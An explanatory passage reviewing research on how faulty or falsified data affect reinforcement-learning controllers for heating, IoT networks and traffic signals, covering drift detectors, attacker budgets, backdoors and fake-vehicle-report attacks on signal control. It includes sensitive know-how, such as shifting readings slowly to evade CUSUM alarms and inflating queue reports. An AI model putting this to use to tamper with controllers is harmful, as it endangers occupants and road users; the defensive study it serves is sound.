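# How corrupted data shift the behaviour of reinforcement-learning controllers and IoT systems

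## How data shape a learning controller, and what counts as drift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Engineers have tried it on heating plant, industrial machines and parts of the power grid. The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of the connected sensors, meters and appliances that supply such programs with measurements. The behaviour of both comes from data. For example, a controller learns from months of temperature and energy readings to start the heating at five on frosty mornings, without an engineer writing that rule. If the readings are wrong, the rule can be wrong too.

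Most corrupted data come from ordinary faults, such as an ageing thermometer or a sensor mounted too close to a radiator, but sometimes a person falsifies the readings. Some of the resulting errors end with the next correct reading, while others last for months because the controller has learned from the bad data.

Much of what researchers know about how data shape a learning controller comes from simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, cites an earlier count by Wang and Hong, who found that only 11% of the reinforcement-learning studies in their sample had reached a real building.

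### A heating controller that learns

A simple example is a room with a thermometer, an electric heater and a controller that makes a decision every hour. The controller reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, receives a score for the past hour, and adjusts its rule for next time. The standard model for this kind of task is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states (here, temperature readings), actions (on and off), transition probabilities (how likely each next temperature is, given the present one and the action), rewards (the hourly scores), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains all the information needed to predict the next. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that buildings meet this assumption only roughly, because a room thermometer only partly captures the heat stored in the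 walls.

The policy is the controller's rule for choosing actions. It is written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. The reward is the number the controller receives after acting. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses a reward that falls as the equipment draws more power and as any of eight zones moves further outside the band from 20 to 26 °C. A weight sets how much energy counts against comfort. The single room needs only a simpler reward, in which the controller loses one point for each kilowatt-hour and one point for each degree below 20 °C at the end of the hour.

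What it tries to maximise is the discounted sum of all future rewards:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a point lost ten hours later weighs about 0.35 of a point lost now. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods in the field, keeps a table of these values and corrects one entry after each step:

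Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state at the end of the hour, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and the learning rate α sets how much a single experience changes the estimate.

Suppose the room is at 20 °C, and the table holds −3.0 for "off" and −3.2 for "on". "Off" has the slightly higher value, so the controller leaves the heater off, and within the hour the room cools to 18 °C. The reward is −2 because the controller has used no energy but the room is two degrees too cold. Let the best entry at 18 °C be −5, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The new value for "off" is −3 + 0.1 × [−2 + 0.9 × (−5) + 3] = −3.35. This is lower than −3.2, so the next time the room is at 20 °C, the controller will turn the heater on.

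If the thermometer sticks at 20 °C during that same hour, the reward is 0 and the next state appears to be 20 °C, where the best entry is −3. The update gives −3 + 0.1 × [0 + 0.9 × (−3) + 3] = −2.97, so "off" still looks best. The false reading enters the update through both the reward and the next state, and prevents the correction.

A table works when there are only a few states. With many sensors, designers replace the table with a neural network that estimates the values for all states, an approach called "deep" reinforcement learning. Correcting the estimate for one reading then also changes the estimates for readings the controller has not received that day.

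Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran a learning controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. It first learned from a month of recorded heat-pump data, then updated itself every midnight after installation using the newest readings. It adjusted a small thermal model of the house and the weights in its cost function rather than a Q-table, but the loop of reading, acting and learning was the same. Other designers stop the learning before installation. The controller in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) was moved from simulation to a real home without further tuning. A false reading can still lead a fixed policy like this to a wrong action, but it doesn't change the policy itself.

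An IoT system has many places where readings can go wrong. *A Survey on Intelligent Internet of Things* (Aouedi, Vu and colleagues, 2024) describes distributed devices that sense their surroundings and pass data to one another and to servers. The sensors are often cheap, so an operator may install hundreds and recalibrate few of them. Their readings travel over remote links that can lose, delay or alter them, and the devices may sit uninspected for years in ceilings and street cabinets. Operators also retrain their models periodically on newly collected data, often without checking it first. *On Deep Reinforcement Learning Security for Industrial Internet of Things* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) lists the large number of connections as a threat in addition to the weaknesses of the neural networks.

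### Five ways in for bad data

Corrupted data affect a controller most directly through its live readings. *On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems* (2022) simulated a building on a summer day in Florida and added a constant 1 °C to its room-temperature reading for twelve hours. The false reading raised energy use above the 1,303.7 kWh that the building needed with a correct sensor. Sensor faults can have the same effect without an attacker. To handle them, *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) places a second neural network ahead of the controller to estimate the true temperature from past readings.

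Recorded training data shape a controller before it makes its first decision, and they can mislead it even when every number is correct. Mulayim and colleagues used a training month in which the thermostat settings were mostly constant, so the indoor temperature hardly changed. They thought this probably made it harder to learn how the house responds to heat.

Rewards may reach the controller separately from its other data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers BCOOLER, a system that its developers tested on the cooling plant of two commercial buildings. BCOOLER's reward is the negative of the plant's energy use over five minutes. With a design like that, an energy meter that reads low would teach the controller that cooling uses less energy than it does, even though the temperature readings would still be correct.

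Retraining streams are the readings that a controller collects during operation and later learns from. Its own actions partly determine those readings. A policy that never heats at 20 °C collects no data on what heating at that temperature would do, so an early mistake can leave later training without the data that would reveal it.

In federated learning, devices keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them. The server receives changed parameters but no readings, so a single device with bad data or a hostile owner can alter the model that all the others get back.

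*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks during training from attacks on a model already in use. It uses "data poisoning" for tampering with training samples and "model poisoning" for tampering with the model's parameters. The distinction between training and use is less clear for a controller that keeps learning, because a false reading can cause a wrong action and then become a training example. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker tampers with, including the environment. For example, an attacker can falsify temperature data by holding a hair dryer to the thermometer, without breaking into any device.

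### What remains once the data are clean

The possible effects of corrupted data look alike while the bad data are still arriving. They differ in what the controller does after someone repairs the sensor or shuts out the attacker.

If the controller acts correctly as soon as its inputs are correct, the error was a deviation, meaning that a false input led an unchanged policy to a wrong action. The building may take longer to recover than the controller, so a slow return to normal temperature does not prove that the policy has changed. In *Development of a hardware-In-the-Loop (HIL) testbed for cyber-physical security in smart buildings* (2022), researchers raised the supply-air setpoint of a test system to 95 °F (35 °C) for one hour. The room warmed to about 80 °F (27 °C), against a target of 75 °F (24 °C), and took another three hours to return to normal.

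If a controller keeps taking wrong actions when its inputs are correct, it shows behavioural drift, a lasting change in what it does in the same situations because of the data it has learned from. How long the drift lasts depends on how the controller learns. In the Q-table above, with α = 0.1 and all else steady, each correct experience removes a tenth of the remaining error in an entry, so it takes 22 of them to bring the error below a tenth of its original size. That takes years for a state that occurs a few times each winter. A frozen policy that learned from bad data does not recover until someone retrains it. A learner that avoids the action it has misjudged does not recover either. For example, if false data have given heating at 20 °C a very low estimated value, a controller that always takes the action with the highest estimate never heats at that temperature, so it never gets the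 experience that would correct the error. This is one reason designers make learners try other actions now and then.

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. Cleaning up the data stream leaves the planted behaviour in the policy and makes no visible difference, because the controller already behaved well on ordinary inputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, although an attacker who can alter the training code has another way to plant one.

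A controller that shifts in response to accurate data is adapting as it should. If the owner insulates the loft, or new tenants work nights, the old policy is no longer right. In the Indiana house, which got quite cold on the first day of the month, the controller raised the weight on temperature in its cost function from about zero to one, then kept raising it slowly, which looks like useful adaptation. During the same month, however, its estimate of the area through which sunshine warms the house fell below zero, an error that implied sunlight cooled the rooms.

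Mulayim and colleagues suspect two causes for such implausible values. Their controller did not deliberately experiment to gather informative data, and the data it learned from did not quite match what the equipment did. The model used a temperature from the return-air duct while the thermostat acted on its own sensor elsewhere, and the heat pump sometimes drew quite different power from what the controller had planned. Control was still tolerable, so implausible values are a reason to investigate but do not show whether the heating works. The controller saved an estimated 20.9% of heat-pump energy compared with a constant setpoint (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%). Part of that came from keeping the house cooler, and the saving was 8.0% after the researchers adjusted for indoor temperature. The occupants complained of discomfort three times.

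### Measuring the change

A simple measure of drift needs no theory of its cause. Choose a fixed set of probe states, enter them by hand so that no sensor fault can touch them, and compare the action probabilities of the old and the new policy. For each probe state the change is

W(s) = ½ Σ | π_old(a | s) − π_new(a | s) |

with the sum running over all actions. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 when the two policies behave identically in that state and 1 when they have no action in common. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, average it over many states to study how fast policies change during training.

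When the controller can only choose "on" or "off", W is the change in the probability of heating. For example, at probe temperatures of 17, 20 and 23 °C, the old policy might heat with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the new one with 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The changes are 0, 0.2 and 0.3, and their mean is about 0.17.

The figure of 0.17 doesn't show whether the change is harmful. Heating at 23 °C is wasteful if the controller has learned from a faulty meter that electricity is free, but correct if a frail new tenant has asked for a warmer flat. Finding harm requires measuring something else, such as energy use or hours outside the comfort band, with trusted instruments. Drift-detection algorithms raise an alarm when data or errors shift, but they don't show whether the change is harmful either.

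The average can also hide a large change that affects few states. A policy that has changed completely in only one of a hundred probe states, such as hard frost, scores 0.01. A backdoor scores zero unless a probe state contains its trigger.

Some drift is just training noise. Schaul and colleagues trained two well-known agents on Atari games and found that the preferred action changed in roughly 9% of states per update for one and 6% for the other. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, the figure was still around 5%. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes this effect, called churn, as unexpected changes in the network's output for states outside the batch it has just trained on. These percentages come from games and need not carry over to a boiler. Even in the Atari experiments, churn dropped sharply when a linear model replaced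 the deep network. Still, blaming a drift of 0.17 on corrupted data requires first retraining the same controller on clean data to see how far it moves anyway.

### What an attacker knows and may change

Researchers who study deliberate corruption have to state what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real intruders know that much, and Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers analyse such attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) considers a black-box attack on a grid controller. The attacker cannot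 open or alter the model, but can observe the state of the grid, query the controller, and change its inputs slightly enough to pass the check for bad data.

Secrecy gives a controller limited protection. Wu and colleagues report experiments by Fan and colleagues in which attacks built against one learning algorithm kept much of their effect on agents trained with others, so an attacker can develop an attack on a substitute agent. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, the attacker estimated the controller's reward function just by observing the controller.

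The attack budget limits how much the attacker may change. If δₜ is the change to the reading at time t, a per-item budget requires |δₜ| ≤ ε for every reading, while a total budget requires Σ |δₜ| ≤ B over the whole record. The two budgets allow different attacks. In a 30-day month with 720 hourly readings, a per-item budget of 0.5 °C lets the attacker shift the readings by 360 degrees in total, and each change could pass for sensor error. A total budget of 20 degrees, with no limit per reading, lets the attacker change ten readings by two degrees each, for example, and make those changes on the coldest nights.

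Budgets also define what a defence promises. Robust reinforcement learning, as Wu and colleagues set it out, looks for the policy that does best under the worst permitted disturbance:

max over π of min over δ ∈ Δ of J(π, δ)

where J is the expected return and Δ is the set of disturbances under consideration. If Δ contains errors of up to half a degree, the result covers errors of up to half a degree. It promises nothing about a loose wire that turns 20 °C into −40 °C.

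## Drift without an attacker: ageing sensors and changing networks

Sensor drift is a gradual change in a sensor's readings that does not reflect a change in the quantity measured. It happens as dust settles on the sensor and heat and electrical stress wear it out, and it develops more slowly than the faults caused by loose wires.

Sensor drift is one cause of concept drift, a change over time in the data distribution or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Concept drift can also occur when every sensor is accurate, for example if construction blocks a radio link.

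### Three years of gas readings

*Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift* (Zheng and Paiva, 2021) tested whether software could correct for sensor drift without recalibrating the sensors. It used a public dataset of 13,910 measurements from 16 chemical sensors, which a laboratory at the University of California San Diego recorded over 36 months. Each measurement captured the sensors' response to one of six gases, such as ammonia or ethanol, and the task was to identify the gas.

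The data come in ten chronological batches. Zheng and Paiva trained a classifier on the first batch, 445 measurements from the first two months, and used the correct answers for later batches only to score its predictions. An operator is in much the same position, because they know the correct answers during the initial calibration but rarely afterwards.

Without correction, accuracy dropped substantially as the sensors aged. The researchers scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1 in the first batch, but on that scale some values in the second batch were as low as −57.8 and as high as 2,624.

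One correction they tried was self-training, in which the classifier labels the new measurements, adds those labelled with at least 99% confidence to its training data, and retrains. To the researchers' surprise, this did worse than leaving the classifier alone. Apparently, many wrong labels passed the 99% threshold and each round of retraining reinforced them. Unlike a frozen classifier, a self-trained one may keep making these mistakes after someone recalibrates the sensor.

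Two other methods estimate the direction in which the data have drifted. Domain regularized component analysis (DRCA) uses the difference between the average of the calibration data and the average of the new data as the main direction of drift, and removes that direction from both. Local discriminant subspace projection (LDSP) does the same but is also designed to keep the calibration examples of different gases apart. Both did much better than no correction, especially in batches 5 to 7. However, Zheng and Paiva picked the settings that gave the best average accuracy, which requires correct answers that an operator doesn't have. They acknowledge that this made the test optimistic.

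The simplest correction subtracts each batch's own average from its measurements. It kept accuracy at 70–75% up to batch 6, or about 18 months, so the classifier still misidentified at least a quarter of the samples. It was the best method on batches 4 to 7 but did much worse after that. Zheng and Paiva show the other accuracies only as curves, so this range is the clearest figure for what software correction achieved without fresh ground truth.

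If a thermometer reads 2 °C too high all month, subtracting the month's average from its readings removes the error completely, but it also removes the difference in average temperature between January and July. The method assumes that the true average has stayed the same, which can't be checked from the sensor's readings alone.

### A network that outgrew its classifier

In the second case, the sensors worked, but the network around them changed. DeltaIoT is a network of 16 battery-powered devices on a KU Leuven campus in Belgium. The devices measure things such as temperature and movement, and pass the data by radio from device to device to a central gateway. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2024) used a simulated version of the network, made for research on systems that change their own settings while they run.

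Every ten minutes, the gateway software chooses a configuration for the network. Four of the devices have two outgoing links each and can split their messages between the two links in six ways, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 configurations. Each configuration's expected packet loss (the share of messages that never arrive) and expected energy use vary with the number of messages and with radio interference.

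The software tries the 1,296 configurations in random order, estimates the packet loss and energy use of each, and stops when it finds one in the best available class. The classes are regions on a chart of packet loss against energy use. An operator defines them from historical data before the system starts and ranks them by preference, with low packet loss mattering most in the main experiment.

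After cycle 250, most configurations fell outside all known classes. Gheibi and Weyns give construction work as an example of a possible cause. Equipment and obstacles add noise to some links, which changes the results of every configuration that sends messages over them. The old classifier had no class or rank for these results. After encountering more than ten such outliers, it accepted whichever old class fitted best, however poor the fit.

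Before the change, the network lost 9.91% of its packets with this classifier and 10.66% with an ideal one, which the researchers built by evaluating every configuration in every cycle. The ideal classifier did slightly worse only by chance, because the software picks at random within a class. After the change, the network lost 38.03% of its packets with the same classifier, now outdated, and 17.65% with the ideal one. The worse radio conditions therefore raised the loss by about 7 percentage points, and the outdated classifier added another 20. Energy use hardly differed, at 14.83 millicoulombs with the outdated classifier and 14.53 with the ideal one.

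The proposed remedy, lifelong self-adaptation, adds a second learning loop that supervises the first. Every ten cycles, it checks whether at least 20% of recent results lie outside the known classes. If so, it fits new classes to them and shows these to an operator, who can correct the boundaries and rank the new classes alongside the old ones. With this feedback, packet loss after cycle 250 was 17.96%, almost as low as with the ideal classifier, and energy use was 14.53 millicoulombs. Without the feedback, packet loss was 38.04%, so detecting the new classes did not help until an operator had ranked them.

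These results come from one simulated network, and the simulator supplied the operator's rankings from known preferences. A real operator might respond hours later or rank a class wrongly. Gheibi and Weyns also varied the order in which the classes appeared, and in three of the six orders the outdated classifier did about as well as the updated one, so this kind of drift isn't always harmful.

The DeltaIoT software could estimate packet loss by itself and only needed someone to decide which of the new results were preferable. A drifting gas sensor, however, requires new measurements, so when Gheibi and Weyns applied lifelong self-adaptation to a gas delivery station in earlier work, someone had to run chemical tests to label some of the new readings. Their software selected which readings to test, with the aim of keeping the number of tests small.

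### How a drift detector works

A classic way to detect drift is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It compares each reading x(t) with an expected value m and adds up the excess:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

The sum S starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k keeps small differences from adding to the sum. Taking the maximum with zero stops a long run of low readings from making the sum negative, which would hide a later rise.

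Suppose a room should be at 20 °C, with m = 20, k = 0.5, h = 5 and no noise. If the thermometer starts to read 1.5 °C too high, each reading adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 to the sum. After five readings S equals the threshold of 5, and the sixth reading pushes it over and triggers the alarm. If the thermometer reads only 0.4 °C too high, each reading contributes 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so S stays at zero and never triggers the alarm. To catch readings that are too low, the operator runs a second sum with the sign of x(t) − m reversed.

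The choice of k therefore decides which offsets the detector can find. The statistics program JMP sets k by default to half the shift the user wants to detect. The threshold h controls the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms, which occur when noise alone pushes the sum over h. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 readings between false alarms for k = 1/2 and h = 5, both measured in standard deviations of the readings. With hourly readings, that is one false alarm every 19 days for a single sensor, but about five a day for a building with a hundred sensors. Doubling h makes false alarms much rarer, but a shift of one standard deviation then takes 21 readings to trigger an alarm instead of 11, again ignoring noise.

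The expected value, m, is hard to choose because it changes with the season. Suppose a thermometer drifts upwards by 0.01 °C an hour in a room that stays at 20 °C. With m fixed at 20, the alarm sounds at hour 82, when the thermometer is 0.82 °C off. If m is instead the average of the previous 24 readings, it drifts along with the thermometer. Each reading is then only 0.125 °C above m, which is less than k, so the alarm never sounds. An attacker can avoid the alarm in the same way by changing the readings slowly.

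ADWIN (adaptive windowing) does not need the length of the comparison period to be set in advance. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to keep a window of recent readings and look for a point that splits it into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it reports a drift and drops the older part. While nothing changes, the window grows, so ADWIN can detect smaller differences. Bifet and Gavaldà proved limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes.

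Two-sample tests compare whole distributions instead of averages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

D = max over x of | F_old(x) − F_new(x) |

Here F(x) is the share of readings at or below x. If 80% of last month's readings but only 50% of this week's are at or below 21 °C, D is at least 0.3. The test can detect that a thermometer has begun to jump between 18 and 22 °C, even if its average is still 20. But it can also raise false alarms. In *LE3D*, Mavromatis, Sanchez-Mompo and colleagues (2022) found a windowed version too sensitive when the data had a strong repeating pattern and the window was large.

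Detectors have different weaknesses, so researchers often combine several. Mavromatis and colleagues use ADWIN, a windowed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the Page–Hinkley variant of CUSUM, and report a drift when a majority agrees. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a stricter rule for a learning system in vehicles, which raises an alarm only when all three of its detectors agree.

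Requiring all three detectors to agree produces fewer false alarms than majority voting but misses more real drifts. For a rough calculation, suppose each detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drift, and that their errors are independent. Majority voting then gives a false alarm 0.7% of the time and catches 90% of real drifts. Requiring all three to agree cuts false alarms to about 0.01% but catches only 51% of real drifts. Detectors that read the same data share some errors, so the real difference would probably be smaller. In the vehicle system, each detector also monitors a different kind of change: one monitors changes in the average, one changes in the shape of a single variable's distribution, and one changes in how variables move together. A drift that affects only how variables move together could therefore pass without an alarm.

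Some drift can't be detected from the inputs alone, only by testing the classifier on samples with known labels. *Reliable IoT network traffic inference* (2025), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a case where the data look the same as before but the correct labels have changed, which makes the classifier useless. For example, if two gases swapped their effects on a sensor, the readings as a whole could look unchanged while the classifier confused one gas with the other.

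### Drift in a controller that learns

Drift is harder to detect when a reinforcement learner controls the system, because its actions affect the readings. If it starts heating earlier in the morning, the temperature record changes even though the thermometer and the building have not. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) therefore compares whole sequences of states and actions. Its measures build on edit operations, the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. If this month's sequences need many more edits to match the old ones than the old ones need to match each other, the environment has probably changed. In the paper's experiments, the measures could distinguish drifted from undrifted conditions at various noise levels.

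A change in the reward can also signal drift. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Salkham and Cahill, who used a moving average of rewards to detect changes in a traffic-control system. This works when the reward comes from a reliable instrument, but in the earlier heating example, the stuck thermometer produced a reward of 0, the best possible score, while the room was getting cold.

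Some changes leave no trace in the data. Suppose a house has a backup heater that the controller uses only in hard frost. If the heater loses half its power in June, every reading until winter is the same as it would have been without the fault. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change dormant if it leaves the probability of every sequence of observations unchanged under the current policy. No amount of passive monitoring can detect such a change, so the controller has to switch the heater on to test it.

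Nguyen and Huynh propose that the system run short test actions and compare the results with two predictions, one for a healthy part and one for a known fault. Suppose a healthy heater warms the room by 2 °C during the test and a heater at half power warms it by 1 °C. If the room warms by 1.2 °C, the shortfall is 0.8 °C, or 80% of the 1 °C shortfall expected at half power. The system therefore estimates that the heater has lost 80% of 50%, or 40%, of its power. It adjusts its control policies to this loss and calculates a cautious lower limit on how well each future task would go. If the limit is too low, it hands that task to a safe fallback. The method assumes that at most one part has changed, and its guarantee depends on the fault model being right. In a real building, test actions also use energy and can annoy the occupants.

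*DARLING* (2026) also adds probing actions to ordinary operation and tests both rewards and state transitions for change. After an alarm, it resets the learner and clears its detection histories. That makes sense if the building has changed, since old experience may be misleading. If the thermometer has drifted, a reset makes things worse, because the controller discards what it learned from good data and starts again with bad data. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* separates the alarm from the reset, and uses an alarm first as a warning to treat past experience with caution. An operator could use the pause to check the sensors before deciding whether to retrain the controller or roll it back.

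### Natural or malicious?

Mavromatis and colleagues also wanted their detector to help with this question. For a week in February 2022, they collected data from eight sensor devices in a laboratory and office space at the University of Bristol, where about a dozen researchers worked. The devices recorded temperature, humidity, air pressure and other measurements every ten seconds.

Each device checks its own readings for drift, then sends its neighbours its conclusion and summary statistics, but not the raw readings. If several similar sensors in the same area drift together, the system classifies the drift as natural, as when a room warms during the day. If only one sensor drifts, the system classifies the drift as abnormal and reports it to an administrator.

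To test the detection step, the researchers generated artificial data streams based on the Bristol measurements and added sudden or gradual shifts. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of drifts that were found. Their system scored up to 97%, and stayed above 83% for shifts at least as large as the variance of the readings. A competing system scored 99.8% when it received the correct label after every sample, but about 32% without the labels, because it reported everything as normal. As with the gas sensors, the high score depended on labels that an operator wouldn't have.

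The scores measure how well the system found drifts that the researchers had added, not how well the comparison between neighbours separated natural from abnormal drift. That comparison can both raise false alarms and miss corrupted readings. Sunlight on one thermometer produces an abnormal drift without any fault or attack. Eight cheap sensors of the same model may collect dust and age together, and the system would then classify their shared error as a real change in the room. An attacker who controls the gateway could shift all of them at once with the same result.

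"Abnormal" is also a weaker claim than "malicious". Mavromatis and colleagues call an abnormal drift malicious if someone caused it on purpose, which is a fact about the person and may leave no mark on the numbers. Bayes' rule makes the difficulty exact:

odds of tampering after seeing the data = odds before × P(data | tampering) / P(data | fault)

If an attacker copies the way a sensor normally ages, the readings are equally likely under tampering and under wear, so they don't change the odds of an attack, whatever algorithm analyses them. Many attackers are less careful. A jump of exactly 2 °C at midnight on ten devices is much more likely under tampering than under wear, so it raises the odds of an attack.

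Otherwise the evidence has to come from other sources, such as access logs and maintenance records. Suppose that 99 out of 100 offsets in a building's history were faults and the other was tampering, and that the access log shows an unknown login on the day the latest offset began. If such a login is 50 times as likely when someone has tampered with the sensor, the odds of tampering rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about one in three. Maintenance records can lower the odds, for example if a technician replaced the sensor that morning and may have forgotten to calibrate it.

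Redundant sensors help to locate an error. If two thermometers disagree, their readings show only that something is wrong, but a third thermometer can show which one differs from the other two. The sensors are more useful if they come from different makers and send their data by different routes, because a production fault or an intruder is then unlikely to affect all of them.

An operator can detect a drifting thermometer without a second one by comparing the heater's power use with what the room should need at the displayed temperature. Suppose a room loses 100 watts for every degree of difference between inside and outside. When it is 0 °C outside, keeping the room at 20 °C takes 2,000 watts. If the thermometer shows a steady 20 °C but the heater is using 2,300 watts, the room is probably at 23 °C and the thermometer is reading 3 °C too low. A partly open window would also raise power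 use, so someone should check the room with a hand-held thermometer before recalibrating the sensor.

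## False reports to trained traffic-signal and building controllers

False readings can mislead a trained controller without any change to its policy. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) simulated a real intersection in Cologne and its traffic to measure how much delay one attacker could cause this way.

### One inflated queue

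The intersection has four approaches with two incoming lanes each. For each of the eight lanes, the controller receives the queue length and how long the first vehicle has waited, which makes 16 inputs. The data come from radio messages that vehicles send to roadside equipment. Every ten seconds, the controller picks one of eight phases, each a combination of green lights for traffic streams that don't conflict. When the phase changes, the first three of the ten seconds are yellow.

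During training, the reward for each ten-second interval was

r = (W_before − W_after) / 200 + (Q_before − Q_after) / 40

W is the total waiting time, in seconds, of the first vehicle in each lane, and Q is the total number of queuing vehicles. For example, if W falls from 120 to 80 and Q falls from 16 to 12, the reward is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

The researchers trained the controller with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that keeps each change to the policy small, and then stopped updating the policy. Without an attack, vehicles waited 5.3 seconds on average with this controller, compared with 38.9 seconds under fixed signal timings.

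The attacker controls the reports from one approach, for example through a hacked roadside device, and can see the queues on that approach and the phase the controller has chosen. The attacker can add fake vehicles to the two reported queues, but can't remove real ones or alter reports from other approaches. With a limit of ten fake vehicles per lane, a lane with three cars can appear to hold 13.

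This changes only two of the 16 inputs. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library and benchmark for testing attacks on reinforcement learners, describes earlier work in which changing a small subset of inputs significantly affected a policy's decisions.

Saleh and colleagues compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The simplest knew nothing about the controller and either added a random number of vehicles or always added the maximum. A more informed attacker recorded the queues on their own approach and the phases that followed, then trained an imitation of the controller on these records. The imitation predicted the phase correctly 79% of the time, and the attacker used it to find the false report most likely to change the controller's choice. White-box attackers used the controller's own parameters. One worked under the same limits, and another could raise or lower all 16 inputs.

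| Attacker | Average wait, up to 10 fake vehicles per lane | Average wait, up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Adds a random number | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Uses an imitation of the controller | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always adds the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| White-box, same limits | 17.0 s | – |
| White-box, may change all inputs | 56.4 s | – |

The two white-box results come from a separate set of runs, in which the imitation attack scored 16.4 seconds.

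Knowing the controller's parameters therefore gained the attacker almost nothing. Reporting more fake vehicles on an approach generally gives it more green time, so the attacker has little to work out. Fake vehicles also don't drive away when the light turns green, so the queue never appears to clear. The attacker's approach had a green light 46% of the time without the attack and 66% with ten fake vehicles per lane. The average wait there fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the wait on the other three approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds.

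Random inflation probably did less damage because it usually added fewer fake vehicles than the limit allowed. With a limit of 20 fake vehicles per lane, it caused about as much delay as constantly adding ten.

The main weakness is therefore the reporting channel. Keeping the controller's parameters secret would not have helped, but limiting which reports the attacker could alter made a large difference, since the wait rose from 17 to 56 seconds without those limits. The policy matters too, though less. When Saleh and colleagues repeated the imitation attack on five newly trained controllers, the average wait was 11.9 seconds and ranged from 10.0 to 13.3, so the controller in the table was unusually vulnerable. Even with 20 fake vehicles per lane, that controller still did better than the fixed timings, and it did worse than them only against the attacker without realistic limits.

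The policy never changed, so all of this is deviation, and the drift measure W(s) would be zero for every probe state. Once the false reports stop, the controller makes a correct decision within ten seconds, although the real queues take longer to clear. If the controller were still learning and calculated its reward from the same reports, the false queues would also distort the reward and could cause drift.

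### Colluding drivers

Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, studied drivers who falsify reports to save time. They simulated 493 vehicles on Monaco's road network, which has 30 intersections with traffic lights, and randomly chose 30 of the vehicles to collude. Each colluder could pose as up to ten vehicles.

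Two colluders who approach the same intersection from different directions compete for the green light, so always claiming to be ten vehicles may not be their best strategy. Qu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to teach the colluders when to exaggerate, and let them exchange information near each intersection.

The colluders waited 15.3 seconds on average when they reported honestly, 1.95 seconds when they always claimed to be ten vehicles, and 1.15 seconds when they used the learned strategy. The ten-vehicle claim achieved about 94% of the learned strategy's reduction in waiting time. The other vehicles waited 25.3 seconds when everyone was honest, 37.6 when the colluders claimed to be ten vehicles, and 40.9 under the learned strategy, although the last two figures varied widely between groups of colluders.

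Qu and colleagues suggest updating the signal policy often as one defence, because colluders might need a year or more of real driving to learn how to exploit it. Frequent updates would hinder the learned strategy but not the simple rule, which requires no learning.

Even reporting a random number between zero and ten cut the colluders' wait to 3.1 seconds. In Cologne, random inflation gave the attacker's own approach its shortest wait, 1.1 seconds, though it harmed the other approaches less than the other inflation attacks did. An attacker who only wants a shorter wait therefore needs even less skill than one who wants to cause a traffic jam.

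### The same weakness without learning

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) shows that this weakness doesn't depend on machine learning. The paper analyses I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, which receives the position and speed of approaching vehicles and calculates the signal plan with the least total delay. I-SIG had reduced delay by 26.6% in tests at real intersections in Arizona and California.

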